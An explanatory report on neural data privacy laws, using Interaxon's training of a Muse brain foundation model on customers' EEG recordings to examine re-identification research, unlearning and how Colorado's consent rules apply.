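# Neural data privacy laws and the training of AI on consumer EEG recordings

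## What the Science investigation found about brainwave headbands

Neural data is information from measuring a person's nervous system activity. Hospitals and research laboratories once collected nearly all of it, under medical and research rules. Companies now sell headbands that collect it in the wearer's bedroom, and a few legislatures have responded with privacy rules specifically for brain recordings. Chile was first, with a constitutional amendment, according to 虎嗅网's *科技巨头想收割你的大脑* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site. Colorado passed a neural data law in 2024, and California followed. In most other places, only general privacy law covers the recordings, if any privacy law does.

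In November 2026 the journal Science reported that makers of brainwave headbands had used customers' recordings to train AI, in some cases without mentioning it in their privacy policies. The best documented case involves Interaxon, a Canadian company whose Muse headband people wear for meditation and sleep. Whether Interaxon did anything unlawful depends on which country's or state's law applies, what the headband records, and what the company did with the recordings.

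### What a headband records

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through sensors on the head. When many neurons in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, are active in sync, their small voltages add up and spread through tissue to the scalp, where a sensor can detect them. Doctors have read these recordings for decades. *What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* (2026) describes how clinicians usually read them: a neurologist looks for abnormal discharges to confirm epilepsy, a sleep technician scores a night's sleep in 30-second segments, and a psychiatrist examines how the signal's strength varies with frequency.

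The Muse, a consumer headband, records EEG through four channels, two on the forehead and two near the ears, while a routine clinical recording uses around twenty electrodes placed by a technician. The headband therefore misses most of the head, and findings from clinical EEG do not automatically apply to it. Tech Times UK's *Muse Users' Brain Data Was Used To Train AI* (2026) points out that the research on what EEG can reveal used other equipment and does not establish what anyone could infer from a Muse recording.

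The headband partly makes up for its limited coverage by recording over a longer period. A clinical EEG is usually done in a single appointment, while a Muse owner may record their sleep at home night after night. Interaxon describes its archive as longitudinal, meaning that it follows the same people over time. Tom's Hardware's *Wearable sleep trackers are using your brainwaves to train AI models* notes that the device also takes other physiological measurements during sleep and turns all the data into reports for the wearer. The newest model, the Muse S Athena, adds a blood oxygen sensor and functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS), which uses light to measure oxygen levels in the front of the brain. A law that defines neural data by its electrical origin might cover the EEG data but not the fNIRS data.

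### Why companies want the recordings

A brain foundation model is an AI model trained on large amounts of brain recordings from many people, then adapted to particular tasks. The idea comes from language models such as those behind ChatGPT. *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* (Hanley, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this approach with earlier practice, in which developers built one model per task using labelled examples. For a seizure detector, an expert had to mark each segment of the training data "seizure" or "non-seizure". A neurologist may spend days going through recordings to extract seconds or minutes of relevant activity, and good practice often calls for several experts to agree on the labels.

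Foundation models are first trained without labels. Developers hide a short piece of a long recording and have the model predict it from what comes before and after. After tens of thousands of these predictions, the model has learned the regularities of brain signals without being told what a seizure or a sleep stage is. Developers then adapt it to a task, often with very few labelled examples. Hanley and colleagues cite a model called BrainWave that needed five examples to detect early-stage Alzheimer's disease accurately.

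This makes a recording of someone's sleep more valuable to a company. The new method can train on unlabelled recordings from healthy people, which under the old method had little use beyond the report generated for the wearer. Developers of language models could gather text from the web, but brainwave data is hard to obtain. Bradbury (2026) points out in *Muse sleep band users weren’t told their brain data was training AI* that this scarcity makes the data very valuable to a company that sells a device for collecting it. Muse staff describe this advantage in the abstract of a talk on a Microsoft page, crediting widespread consumer adoption with enabling "extensive neural data collection" during everyday use.

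A headband maker may have a further reason to want recordings from its own device. *BrainCodes* (2026) introduces a small EEG foundation model of the same name and includes what its authors believe is the first benchmark of such models on consumer wearables. In one test, which used Muse recordings of people imagining movements, the new model reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each category) of 0.59, and the best competing model reached 0.51. On a second Muse task, the differences between the leading models were smaller than the variation in each model's own results. Models pretrained on other equipment may transfer poorly to four sensors. If so, a competitor would have difficulty finding downloadable data to replace an archive of Muse recordings. But this inference rests on two tasks in one paper, and the tasks may simply be difficult.

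The adaptability of these models also creates the central privacy problem. Someone who buys a headband to track sleep agrees, at most, to sleep tracking, but a model trained on the recordings can later be used for purposes that neither the customer nor the company had in mind at the time. Many privacy laws include a purpose limitation rule, which bars a company that collects data for one purpose from using it for an incompatible one. It is harder to say how far such a rule restricts the training of a general-purpose model, because training has no single purpose to compare with the original one. Scientific American's *Do Brain-Decoding Devices Threaten People’s Privacy?* reports ethicists' broader concern that, without regulation, wearables could give technology companies new and more precise data about people's internal reactions to what they see online.

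### The investigation

Science carried out the investigation with the AI Accountability Network of the Pulitzer Center, which funds journalism. The Pulitzer Center's page for the project is titled *The Global Harvesting of Brain Data*. Bradbury says the work took a year. It was published in early November 2026. People were summarising the Muse findings on social media by 8 November, and Tom's Hardware covered them on 9 November.

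The investigators found that consumer neurotechnology companies had built up tens of millions of hours of EEG recordings. Tom's Hardware reports that several of the companies were using the recordings to develop brain foundation models and had initially failed to spell out that use in their privacy policies. 許 (2026), in *同意看睡眠報告不等於授權腦波 穿戴裝置蒐集數千萬小時隱私訓練AI*, a Chinese-language account of the same investigation, writes that most of the companies had not clearly disclosed it. "Several" is safer than "most" because detailed accounts of training on customers' recordings exist for only two companies, Interaxon and Emotiv.

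Emotiv, which makes EEG headsets, used recordings from owners of its high-end devices to train what it calls a Large Brain Model. It has since changed its terms to require opt-in consent, so it must get permission before using the data. The Science investigation also describes Piramidal, a start-up working with the Cleveland Clinic, a large American hospital group. Piramidal used more than four million hours of EEG to build a seizure detector that caught 90% of seizures in preliminary research. The investigation presents this as an example of the technology's medical potential and does not accuse Piramidal of using headband customers' data. The example shows why companies pursue these models, and a flat ban on training with brain recordings would also block medical tools like this one.

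### What Interaxon did with Muse recordings

Interaxon used about 50,000 hours of its customers' EEG recordings to train a brain foundation model, after removing users' names and email addresses. Its privacy policy at the time did not mention that user data could train AI. When Science raised this with the company, its chief marketing officer, Nadia Kumentas, agreed that users should be explicitly informed. Interaxon then revised the policy, but it had already trained the model. According to Tech Times UK, models of this type may learn to recognise patterns such as those of a seizure, but the investigation did not establish that Interaxon's can.

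*A Simple Review of EEG Foundation Models* (2025) compared the recordings used to train earlier models. The largest collection in the survey, used for a model called Brant-2, had 40,907 hours, while its predecessor, Brant, had used 2,528. Interaxon, a consumer company, had gathered 50,000 hours from people tracking their sleep and meditation, more than any collection in the survey. Piramidal's four million hours far exceed that total. Hours are a crude measure here, however, because an hour from four sensors contains much less signal than an hour from a full set of electrodes.

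Muse advertised the model publicly when it launched the Athena headband in March 2025, describing it as a "Foundational Brain Model" trained on more than 80,000 sessions from what the company called the world's largest EEG database. Three months later, Muse announced that the database held over a billion minutes of brain activity from more than 16 million sessions, and that this data "underpins" the model. The announcement also listed possible uses for the model, including grouping people by neural patterns that may reflect early cognitive decline. In it, Kumentas describes brain activity as a language that foundation models can learn.

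These releases complicate the charge that Interaxon hid what it was doing. Anyone who read its business announcements in 2025 could have worked out that customers' recordings were training an AI model. But a customer setting up a headband reads the app's consent screens and perhaps the privacy policy, and has no reason to look for a press release. Most privacy laws that require notice concern what a company tells the people whose data it collects. Advertising the model to investors and researchers does little to meet that duty. It also makes the gap in the privacy policy harder to explain as an oversight, because the company plainly thought the training was worth announcing.

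If the model in the March 2025 announcement is the one Science investigated, as seems likely, at least some of the training took place before that month, which matters because several neural data laws are only a few years old. The archive's billion minutes are about 16.7 million hours, so the 50,000 hours Interaxon reported to Science would be roughly 0.3% of it. That is hard to reconcile with the June headline, which described a model "trained on the world's largest EEG dataset". Either the headline was imprecise, or Interaxon trained on more data than it reported to Science. The March figure of 80,000 sessions is more consistent with 50,000 hours, since the sessions would have averaged a little under 40 minutes each, which is plausible for a mix of short meditations and whole nights.

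If 50,000 hours is the right total, more than 99% of the archive has not yet been used to train a model, so Interaxon can still ask customers for permission before using those recordings. It is too late to keep the 50,000 hours out of training. Each recording used in training slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers, and the effect of one person's data is spread across all those numbers. Deleting a recording from Interaxon's servers therefore doesn't change the model. Bradbury calls removing the recording's influence from the model "extremely difficult", and the sure way to do it is to retrain the model without that recording.

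### How common the gaps in privacy policies are

Interaxon's policy was typical of its industry. Science reviewed 57 companies that collect brain data, and only six explicitly promised not to sell it. More than two-thirds allowed the data to pass to a company that acquired them. Eleven had privacy policies that covered only website visitors, and four had no privacy policy.

The last two figures together make fifteen companies, over a quarter of the total, whose customers had no published terms covering the recordings from the device. Those customers could not have learned from a policy whether the company trained AI on their recordings or what else it did with them. The six companies that had not ruled out selling brain data have not necessarily sold any, because a review of policies can only show what companies have reserved the right to do. The transfer clauses are also common in commercial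 privacy policies, but their effect is more unusual when the main asset being sold is an archive of brain recordings, because the buyer may have plans for it that the original company never had.

In an earlier review, from 2024, the Neurorights Foundation, a nonprofit that campaigns for legal protection of brain activity and mental privacy, examined the policies and user agreements of 30 companies selling consumer neurotechnology. It found that 29 of them appeared to have access to customers' neural data with no meaningful limits. Two-thirds of the companies could share the data with third parties and two were already selling it, according to 虎嗅网. The Digital Speaker's *Mind Your Data*, a blog and so a weaker source, reports that 12 let customers both withdraw consent and request deletion.

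The two reviews do not establish a trend, because they covered different sets of companies and counted different things. The 2024 figures concern access, sharing and deletion, while those from 2026 concern sale, acquisition and whether a relevant policy existed. Written limits were rare in both years. Colorado's and California's laws came between the two reviews, but most of the companies Science looked at still made no promise against selling brain data. The practical change since 2024 is that access to a large archive now has an obvious use in training AI, and a company can profit from that without selling any recordings. Interaxon already markets a Muse feature for deepening sleep by citing AI models "trained on large-scale EEG data". A promise not to sell, which only six companies made, would not have stopped Interaxon from training its model.

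### Five questions for each law

Whether a privacy law protected Muse customers depends on the same five questions in every jurisdiction, but the answers vary considerably.

1. **Does the law reach the company?** Interaxon has its headquarters in Toronto and sells to people in other countries. Some privacy laws apply to any business that serves local residents, and others only to businesses above a certain size.

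2. **Does it cover the recordings?** Some laws name neural data, and their definitions vary. Others protect a wider class of sensitive data, such as health data, and a sleep or meditation recording from a healthy person may or may not belong to it.

3. **What notice or consent did it require?** A law can demand opt-in consent, let the company go ahead until the customer objects, or ask only for an accurate privacy policy. Interaxon's policy did not mention AI training, so even the mildest of these is in issue.

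4. **Does removing names end its protection?** Interaxon stripped out names and email addresses. Many laws exempt de-identified data, but they set different tests for it, and researchers have shown that EEG can sometimes identify a person without a name attached.

5. **Who can enforce it, and with what remedy?** In some places customers can sue, and in others only a regulator or attorney general can act. The remedy matters as much, since a fine or an order to delete recordings leaves the trained model in place. Only a model deletion order, which requires the company to destroy a model built on unlawfully obtained data, would deal with the 50,000 hours that Interaxon has already used.

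## Whether brain recordings without names can still identify people

Most privacy statutes stop applying once nobody can reasonably link the data to a person. Whether data meets that test depends partly on how easily someone could work out whose it is, however the law words the test. Interaxon removed names and email addresses before it trained its model, and Tech Times UK reports that Interaxon's revised policy describes the training data as "de-identified". If a law accepts that description, the company may have had few or no obligations to its customers under that law. But removing names does much less to de-identify the data if a brainwave recording can identify a person the way a fingerprint can.

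Researchers use "re-identification" both for singling out, which means showing that two recordings come from the same person, and for identifying, which means attaching a name to a recording. Pernet, Arvaneh and colleagues (2026), in *An expert consensus on identification likelihood in NeuroImaging data*, complain that many papers report identification when they have only demonstrated singling out, and that lawyers then take the claim literally.

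### How researchers match a recording to a person

To find out whether a nameless recording came from Alice, someone needs a second recording already known to be hers. They can't compare the two signals directly, because Alice's brain never produces the same trace twice. *Advancing Brainwave-Based Biometrics* (Fallahi, Arias-Cabarcos and Strufe, 2025) used one-second samples from 93 electrode positions, each containing 46,500 voltage readings.

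The first step is therefore to reduce each recording to features that stay fairly stable from day to day. A simple one is the power spectrum, the strength of the signal at each frequency. Neural networks find better ones. Developers train a network on recordings labelled by person to convert each sample into a short list of numbers, called an embedding, so that embeddings from the same person are close together and those from different people are far apart. Fallahi and colleagues trained their network on 230 people and tested it on 100 others, so a matcher built from other people's recordings can work on Alice. It also picks up blinks and muscle tension, which aren't brain activity but do differ between people.

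The second step is to measure the distance between Alice's embedding and the unknown one, and declare a match if it falls below a threshold. Loosening the threshold reduces how often Alice is rejected but increases how often strangers are accepted as her. Researchers usually summarise performance with the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where both mistakes are equally common. It is 50% for random guessing and zero for a perfect system.

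### Why the number of candidates matters

An equal error rate measures how often a system errs when comparing two recordings. Fallahi and colleagues found that this rate stayed about the same whether they tested a handful of people or 99. But identifying one person in a group gets harder as the group grows, because each additional candidate is another chance of a false match.

The study used each person's first session as the reference and tried to match four seconds of data from later sessions, at three thresholds. The first two columns below show the measured results. For illustration, the others show the false match rate multiplied by the number of candidates.

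| Strangers wrongly accepted | Chance of accepting the right person | False matches among 100 people | Among 10,000 | Among 1 million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 72% | 1 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 50% | 0.1 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 35% | 0.01 | 1 | 100 |

With 100 candidates and the middle threshold, the attacker finds Alice half the time and rarely flags anyone else. With a million candidates, even the strictest threshold produces about a hundred false matches, and the attacker misses Alice two times out of three. With more data (two reference sessions and 16 seconds of signal), the system accepted the right person 80% of the time at that threshold, but a million candidates would still produce about a hundred false matches.

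Brain scans also become harder to match to a person as the number of possible matches grows. Pernet and colleagues cite work on matching MRI scans to photographs after researchers had removed the face from the scan. Accuracy was 9.6% with 157 possible matches, 0.8% with 6,500 and 0.03% with 865,000.

### Repeat sessions and few sensors

Much of the press coverage of EEG identification relies on studies of small groups. Tech Times UK cites a 2018 Korea University study that identified 17 people from resting EEG with a mean accuracy of 88.4%, compared with about 6% for guessing. *A Survey on Bridging EEG Signals and Generative AI* (2025) lists higher accuracies, including 98.96% across 102 people imagining speech, but concludes that reliable identification over long periods remains a significant challenge.

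Many studies should be read with caution because they recorded each person only once. A classifier trained and tested on a single session may recognise that session's electrode positions and background noise as much as the person. Fallahi and colleagues avoided this problem by using 6,007 sessions from 345 people, recorded over more than five years. Their overall equal error rate was 10.28%. It rose from 6.7% for sessions a day apart to 14.3% for sessions a year apart, which is still far better than chance but suggests that EEG, unlike fingerprints, changes with time.

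Identification is more accurate in smaller groups, even when the training and test recordings come from separate sessions. Muhaimin and Nagarajan (2026), in *Riemannian Suppression of Cross-Session Identity Leakage in Motor-Imagery EEG*, used public recordings of 54 people who each attended two sessions. Their best attack, trained on the first session, matched about 90% of the samples from the second to the right person, compared with 1.85% by guessing. This is strong evidence that someone could link two nameless datasets containing the same people, though the link alone wouldn't reveal their names.

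The studies above used laboratory caps with 20 or more electrodes. The evidence on headbands is thinner:

- *MusicID* (2020) used real Muse headbands. Its authors recorded 20 people listening to music over six weeks and identified them with more than 97% accuracy.
- Fallahi and colleagues simulated a Muse 2 by discarding every channel of their laboratory data except the four at the headband's positions. The equal error rate rose from 10.28% to 18.18%, or 13.07% with four seconds of signal.
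- Fuhrmeister, Pelzer and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Privacy and Utility*, used two-channel sleep recordings made in people's homes and identified 35 people with 86% accuracy.
- Fallahi, Arias-Cabarcos and Strufe (2026), in *NeuroShield*, trained an identification model on 15,762 people and then adapted it to a 14-channel consumer headset. The error rate was 14.75% with one second of signal and 9.57% with four, in a dataset of only 30 people.

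The sleep study's data are the closest to what Interaxon holds, but its result may be inflated. Fuhrmeister and colleagues do not report testing on a night excluded from the training data, and they note that noise from the device or the home could make some people easier to recognise. The Muse simulation could err in either direction. Its laboratory sensors probably recorded a cleaner signal than a headband on a sleeping person would, which could overstate how easily people can be identified, but it used only four seconds of data, a tiny fraction of a night, which could understate it.

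The position of the sensors seems to matter less than their number. *Smart Wearable EEG Devices*, a review, notes that headbands mostly miss the back of the head, where Fallahi and colleagues found the most identifying information. But with 12 electrodes, the error was only slightly lower at the back of the head (15.1%) than at the front (15.7%).

So a few sensors are enough to tell a few dozen people apart, including with a Muse. None of these experiments tried to identify people among thousands of real Muse sleep recordings. Interaxon, which has more than 16 million sessions, is one of the few organisations that could run that test.

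### The need for a named reference recording

The best argument that nameless EEG is safe in practice is that an attacker who wants to name the person in a Muse recording needs another recording of that person with a name on it, and almost nobody has one. Labelled photographs of faces, by contrast, are common on social media.

Pernet and 25 co-authors rated 34 types of brain data from 1 to 5 on how likely each was to identify someone and how likely it was to single someone out. Raw EEG scored 2 for identifying and 3 for singling out, and the EEG power spectrum scored 2.5 and 4. They classed both as "distinctive", meaning that the data contain unique features but pose no obvious risk of identification. Only raw structural MRI and CT scans, from which software can reconstruct a face, counted as "identifiable". They put raw fNIRS, which the newest Muse headband also records, in the lowest category,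 because small shifts in sensor position make recordings hard to match between sessions.

Differences in equipment also make identification harder. A hospital EEG would be the most likely source of a named recording to compare against, but hospitals restrict access to their records and use different hardware from consumer headsets. When Fallahi and colleagues compared recordings from two dissimilar makes of headset, the error rate rose to between 39% and 44%, not far from guessing. Very few people in their training data had used both headsets, so a matcher trained on more people who had might do better.

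I think this argument holds for a stranger who finds a single nameless recording, but it is weaker for other people. The panel members are neuroimaging researchers who want to share data more freely, and they based their ratings on expert opinion without running attacks. They also say the ratings may need revising as reference datasets grow.

Consumer headbands are creating such datasets. Interaxon's customers have accounts, so the company would already hold named recordings made on the same device, as would a buyer that acquired both the accounts and the archive.

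Banville, Abou Jaoude and colleagues (2024), some of them Interaxon staff, used what they call the company's anonymized database of Muse users for *Do try this at home*. The database had no names, but it kept each person's recordings together, along with their age and sex. The researchers could pick out 497 meditation sessions by four people and 539 nights of sleep from another four, and they knew that 138 people appeared in both of their main datasets. Press accounts do not say whether the data for the foundation model had the same structure. If it did, an attacker who matched one night to a name would get that person's whole history.

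The personal details that accompany a recording may also identify someone more easily than the brainwaves do. Pernet and colleagues deliberately left these details out of their ratings, but warn that age, postcode and similar facts often identify people when combined. In their example, a neighbour who knows that a woman took part in a study finds her in the data by her age and occupation.

### Inferring age and health

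A recording can reveal something about a person without revealing who they are. Banville and colleagues predicted Muse users' ages from their recordings, using data from more than 5,200 people. The typical error was 7.6 years from a night's sleep and 9.3 years from a meditation session, compared with 11.4 and 12.1 years from always guessing the median age. The recordings therefore contain information about age, but the predictions are a poor way to narrow down candidates. *Characterizing Population EEG Dynamics throughout Adulthood* likewise found subtle sex differences and gradual changes with age in more than 6,000 people recorded outside the laboratory.

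Claims that EEG can reveal health or personality go beyond the Muse evidence. Tech Times UK mentions research linking EEG to personality traits, mental health, neurological conditions and substance use, but that research used other equipment. Banville and colleagues had no clinical information about their subjects, so they could not test whether a brain that looked older than the person's actual age was a sign of illness.

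Whether a recording can identify someone affects whether it legally counts as personal data, while what can be inferred about that person affects whether it belongs to a more strictly protected category, such as health data. Inference matters most for recordings that still have a name attached, because a prediction about an unknown person is hard to use against them.

### Altering the signal to hide identity

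If removing names is not enough, a company could try to remove the identifying features from the signal itself. Sadiq and Toorani, of the University of South-Eastern Norway, studied one way to do this in *Differentially Private EEG Feature Anonymization* (2026). Differential privacy adds calibrated random noise so that no single person has much effect on the released data. Press coverage of the Muse case quotes their warning that conventional anonymisation is often insufficient for signals like EEG, but this is a premise of their work, not a finding. They measured how much the noise made clinical EEG features less useful, and left extensive re-identification attacks to future research.

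Adding noise to protect privacy can remove most of the useful signal from recordings without fully hiding whose they are. When Muhaimin and Nagarajan applied standard differential privacy to recordings of nine people, attacks still identified the person in 22% to 34% of samples, compared with 11% for guessing. The accuracy of software that decoded which movement the person was imagining fell to between 29% and 36%, compared with 25% for guessing.

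More targeted methods preserve more of the signal, but their success depends on whether the attacker can train a new model on the altered recordings. Fuhrmeister and colleagues trained a network to rewrite sleep recordings so that software could still recognise the sleep stages but not the sleeper. Identification accuracy fell from 86% to 3%, which is no better than guessing, while sleep-stage accuracy fell only from 78% to 76%. But when they trained a new identification model on the rewritten recordings, its accuracy was 65%. The first model had failed because it relied on features that the rewriting had moved, and the new model could learn to find them.

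Muhaimin and Nagarajan found something similar when they tested a mathematical transform that evens out differences between people in how their EEG channels vary together. On their 54-person dataset, it cut the success rate of the strongest of five attacks from about 90% to 9.9%. Two other attacks, which use different properties of the signal, still reached 34% and 38%. A company that tests its anonymisation against only one attack can therefore get a very misleading result.

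### Whether a trained model retains recordings

A foundation model stores the numbers that training adjusted, not the recordings themselves, but it can still memorise some of its training data. Tai (2026), in *Pretrained, Frozen, Still Leaking*, tested three EEG foundation models for several kinds of leak and did not recover any raw brainwaves.

Tai also tried membership inference, which tests whether a particular recording was in the training data, usually by checking whether the model performs unusually well on it. The results ranged from 0.50 to 0.70, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. These tests targeted small classifiers attached to the foundation models, so they reveal little about the data used to train the foundation models themselves. Wang, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2026), in *Membership Inference Attacks Expose Participation Privacy in ECG Foundation Encoders*, studied models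 of heart signals and concluded that withholding the raw signals does not guarantee that participation stays private. Their result may or may not apply to EEG.

This kind of attack would expose little about a Muse owner. The attacker generally needs a copy of the recording already and learns only that Interaxon trained on it, which mostly reveals that the person owns a headband. The same attack on a clinical model could reveal a diagnosis. A reliable membership test might be more useful to customers than to attackers, because customers could check whether a company had trained on their data.

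Tai found a much clearer leak in embeddings, the compressed summaries of recordings that the models produce. A simple decoder could recover part of a recording's power spectrum from its embedding, even for people who were not in the decoder's training data. An attacker with reference samples from the same 20 people could use one model's embeddings to identify the right person 95% of the time. With two-channel sleep recordings from 13 people, the figure was only 20%. This leak affects recordings fed into a finished model, not the ones used to train it. A company that deletes raw recordings but keeps the embeddings has not necessarily made its data anonymous.

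The 95% figure comes from comparing pieces of the same recording, which is easier than matching recordings from separate sessions. Fallahi and colleagues tested LaBraM, one of the models in Tai's audit, across sessions, and its error rates of 44% and 47% were close to chance. After they retrained it to recognise people, its error on the larger dataset fell to 10.27%. A network trained from scratch to identify people had an error of 10.25%, so starting from the foundation model did not improve identification on that dataset.

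### Why one person's data is hard to remove

Each training step uses a batch of recordings to adjust the model's numbers, and the adjustment depends on what those numbers already were:

new numbers = old numbers − step size × correction(old numbers, batch)

Suppose Alice's recording was in batch 500. Even if the developer saved the adjustment from that step and subtracted it later, this wouldn't remove all of the recording's effect. The adjustment at step 501 depended on numbers that already included that effect, as did every adjustment after it, so all of them would have been slightly different without her recording.

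Retraining from scratch without Alice's recordings solves the problem, but it takes as much computation as the original training and would have to be repeated for the next request. A developer can reduce this work by dividing the data into groups before training, training a separate model on each and combining their answers, so that a deletion affects only one group. That doesn't help with a model already trained in the ordinary way. Approximate methods train the existing model a little further to make it behave as if it had never had the data. They take less computation, but it is difficult to check that they worked. If a membership test could barely detect the recording before the deletion, failing to detect it afterwards is little evidence that the deletion worked.

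Even retraining requires the company to know which recordings are Alice's. If Interaxon kept a key connecting accounts to training recordings, it can find hers, but it can also still link the supposedly nameless data to her. If it destroyed every such link, it has a stronger claim to have de-identified the data, but it may be unable to honour her request. A model deletion order avoids this difficulty because nobody has to find Alice's recordings to destroy the whole model.

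## Colorado and other states that require consent first

Six US states have passed laws that specifically protect neural data. Pluribus News' *States race to protect your brain waves as neurotech goes mainstream* (2026) listed five in the middle of the year (Colorado, California, Connecticut, Montana and Vermont), and Delaware's governor signed a sixth in September. California lets a company use the data until the customer objects, while the other five require the customer's permission first.

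Of those five laws, only Colorado's was in force when Interaxon announced its brain foundation model in March 2025, so the other four did not cover the company's use of recordings up to then. Colorado's law may not protect a Muse user in Denver either, because Interaxon may do too little business in the state for the law to apply, and an ambiguity in the law's definitions could exempt AI training from the consent rule.

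### What Colorado changed in 2024

The Colorado Privacy Act, a general privacy law in force since July 2023, already gave extra protection to "sensitive data", such as information revealing someone's religion or health. The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 24-1058* (2024) added data about the body and the nervous system to that category. Law Week Colorado's *New Colorado Law Protects Consumer Biological and Neural Data* (2024) reports that three representatives and no senators opposed the bill in the final votes, and that the governor signed it on 17 April 2024.

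In the bill's opening findings, the legislators explain why they singled out brain recordings. People who wear these devices can't choose which neural information they disclose, and they are unlikely to understand how much of it a company can decode, now or in the future. Health privacy laws protect recordings made in medical settings, but the legislators found that consumer wearables generally operated without any data protection standards.

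Colorado's amendment took effect on 7 August 2024, according to *US State Legislation to Protect Neural Data* (Collins, 2026), a comparison of state laws from the Neurorights Foundation. It applies to any processing of sensitive data from that date, and processing includes use as well as collection. The amendment therefore applies if Interaxon trained its model in September 2024 on a recording from 2022, but not if it did the same training in July 2024. Press accounts don't give the training dates.

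### Does the law reach Interaxon?

The Colorado Privacy Act can apply to a company in Toronto that sells to Colorado residents, but only if the company handles enough of their data. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, the threshold is the personal data of at least 100,000 Colorado consumers in a year, or of at least 25,000 if the company also earns revenue or gets a discount by selling personal data. HB 24-1058 did not change these thresholds.

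Interaxon is unlikely to have 100,000 headband owners in Colorado. The state has less than 2% of the US population, so a company with customers spread evenly across the country would need more than five million to have 100,000 there. Interaxon's archive held about 16 million sessions in June 2025. Five million owners would average about three sessions each, which is presumably too few for people who buy a headband for sleep or meditation.

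However, the count can include people who don't own a Muse. The act defines personal data, in *Section 6-1-1303* of the Colorado Revised Statutes, to include information that a company can reasonably link to someone through an online identifier, so a company that tracks visitors to its website may be handling personal data about all of them. Interaxon could pass 100,000 because of Coloradans who looked at a Muse online and never bought one, and only its own records would show whether it did. The lower threshold is less likely to matter, because it also requires the company to sell personal data, and Science's findings about Interaxon concern training.

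### Is a Muse recording sensitive data?

HB 24-1058 defines neural data as information that comes from "measurement of the activity of an individual's central or peripheral nervous systems" and that a device can process or help to process. EEG from a Muse plainly fits this definition. The bill adds neural data to the list of sensitive data indirectly, through the category "biological data". It defines biological data as data from measuring a person's body or its functions that is "used or intended to be used" for identification, and a separate sentence states that biological data includes neural data.

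That sentence has two possible meanings:

- All neural data is sensitive, whether or not anyone uses it for identification.
- Neural data is one kind of biological data, so it is sensitive only when a company uses it, or intends to use it, to identify people.

The difference determines whether the consent rule covers Interaxon's training. Training a foundation model doesn't identify anyone, so Interaxon needed consent for it only if all neural data counts as sensitive, regardless of the identification condition. Interaxon sorts its customers' recordings by person, but presumably through their accounts rather than by recognising their brainwaves. A company whose headset unlocked a phone by recognising its owner's EEG would need consent under either meaning.

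The word "intended" is also hard to apply to a general-purpose model. Fallahi and colleagues retrained an existing EEG foundation model to recognise people. A company could train a model without consent because it had no plan to identify anyone, then decide a year later to adapt it in the same way. The original recordings would then have helped to build an identification system.

The law probably treats all neural data as sensitive. Its definition of biological data already covers measurements of a person's "neural properties", so the extra sentence would add nothing if neural data still had to meet the identification condition. Courts usually avoid reading a sentence as redundant. The legislators' findings also list neural data separately from biological data and attach the condition only to the latter. And a consumer headset rarely needs to identify its wearer from their brainwaves, so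 the condition would exclude most of the products the legislators were worried about. Magee, Ienca and Farahany (2024), in *Beyond neural data*, read the law this way too, although they criticise it on other grounds.

A company could still make a reasonable argument for the opposite reading. Findings carry less weight than the operative text, and legislators could have settled the question by listing neural data separately. Magee and his co-authors report that legislators narrowed their original definition of biological data to data used for identification in response to lobbying. A defence lawyer could argue that this compromise was meant to apply to neural data too.

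Other categories of sensitive data help a Muse user less. Data that reveals a health condition is sensitive, but a healthy person's sleep recording may not reveal one. Biometric data that "may be processed" to identify someone uniquely is also sensitive, and researchers have shown that EEG can be processed this way. But the state's rules, in Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Privacy Act Regulations*, define biometric data with the same words about actual or intended use, so this category has the same problem.

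### What consent did Interaxon need?

The law firm Baker Donelson explains that a company must obtain consent before it processes or sells sensitive data. Consent means a clear act by which the customer gives specific and informed agreement. A customer does not consent by accepting broad terms of use that mix data processing with unrelated matters, by closing a pop-up, or by agreeing because of a "dark pattern", a design that manipulates people into a choice.

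Interaxon's privacy policy did not mention AI training, so customers could not have given informed consent to training by accepting it. The app probably did not ask for consent on a separate screen either, because Interaxon's marketing chief conceded that users should be explicitly informed, which suggests the app was not already informing them. If all neural data is sensitive and Colorado's law applies to Interaxon, the company probably broke the law by training on Coloradans' identifiable recordings after 7 August 2024.

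Interaxon had duties even if the recordings were only ordinary personal data. The summary of the Colorado General Assembly's *Colorado Privacy Act* (2021) lists duties to be transparent, specify the purposes of processing, minimise data and avoid secondary use, which is Colorado's version of purpose limitation.

Interaxon could argue that training was not a secondary use, because customers wanted useful sleep reports and a better model produces better reports. This is plausible for the sleep feature, which Muse markets by pointing to its AI models. The argument is harder to make for grouping people by possible signs of cognitive decline, which the company also advertised as a use for its foundation model. Even if training was compatible with the original purpose, the company still had to be open about it.

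The act also requires a written data protection assessment for any processing that creates a heightened risk of harm, which includes processing sensitive data. Connecticut's law has a similar requirement, under which the company must weigh the benefits to itself, its customers and the public against the risks to customers' rights, taking account of what customers would reasonably expect. If Interaxon wrote an assessment for its training, the document would show whether anyone considered asking customers first. Failing to write a required assessment is a separate violation.

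### Does removing names and email addresses end the protection?

The Colorado Privacy Act covers only personal data, and data stops being personal once a company has de-identified it. Removing names and email addresses doesn't achieve that by itself. A company must meet every part of the test:

- Nobody can reasonably use the data to infer information about an identifiable person, or link it to that person or their device. A recording that still carries an account number or a headband's serial number would probably fail.
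- The company takes reasonable measures to ensure that nobody can associate the data with an individual. Deleting names is one such measure, but destroying the key that connects recordings to accounts would matter more.
- It publicly commits to using the data only in de-identified form and to not trying to re-identify it.
- It contractually requires anyone who receives the data to follow the same rules. If Interaxon trained the model entirely in-house, there may have been no recipients.

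The public commitment is the easiest part of the exemption to check. Interaxon could not rely on the exemption unless it had made such a commitment, in its old privacy policy or elsewhere, however thoroughly it had removed identifying details from the data. Its revised policy calls the training data "de-identified", but that description does not commit the company to keeping the data that way.

If Interaxon kept a separate file linking each nameless recording to an account, the recordings were at best "pseudonymous". The Colorado Revised Statutes treat pseudonymous data as personal data, so the company would have had to meet the same consent rule as if it had left the names in.

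An identifiable person is one whom somebody can "readily" identify. Without a key linking recordings to names, that depends on how easily someone could match the brainwaves to a named recording. Strangers rarely have a named recording to compare. Interaxon has many, but it could argue that people are not readily identifiable if it would have to build a matching tool and run it against its own customer accounts.

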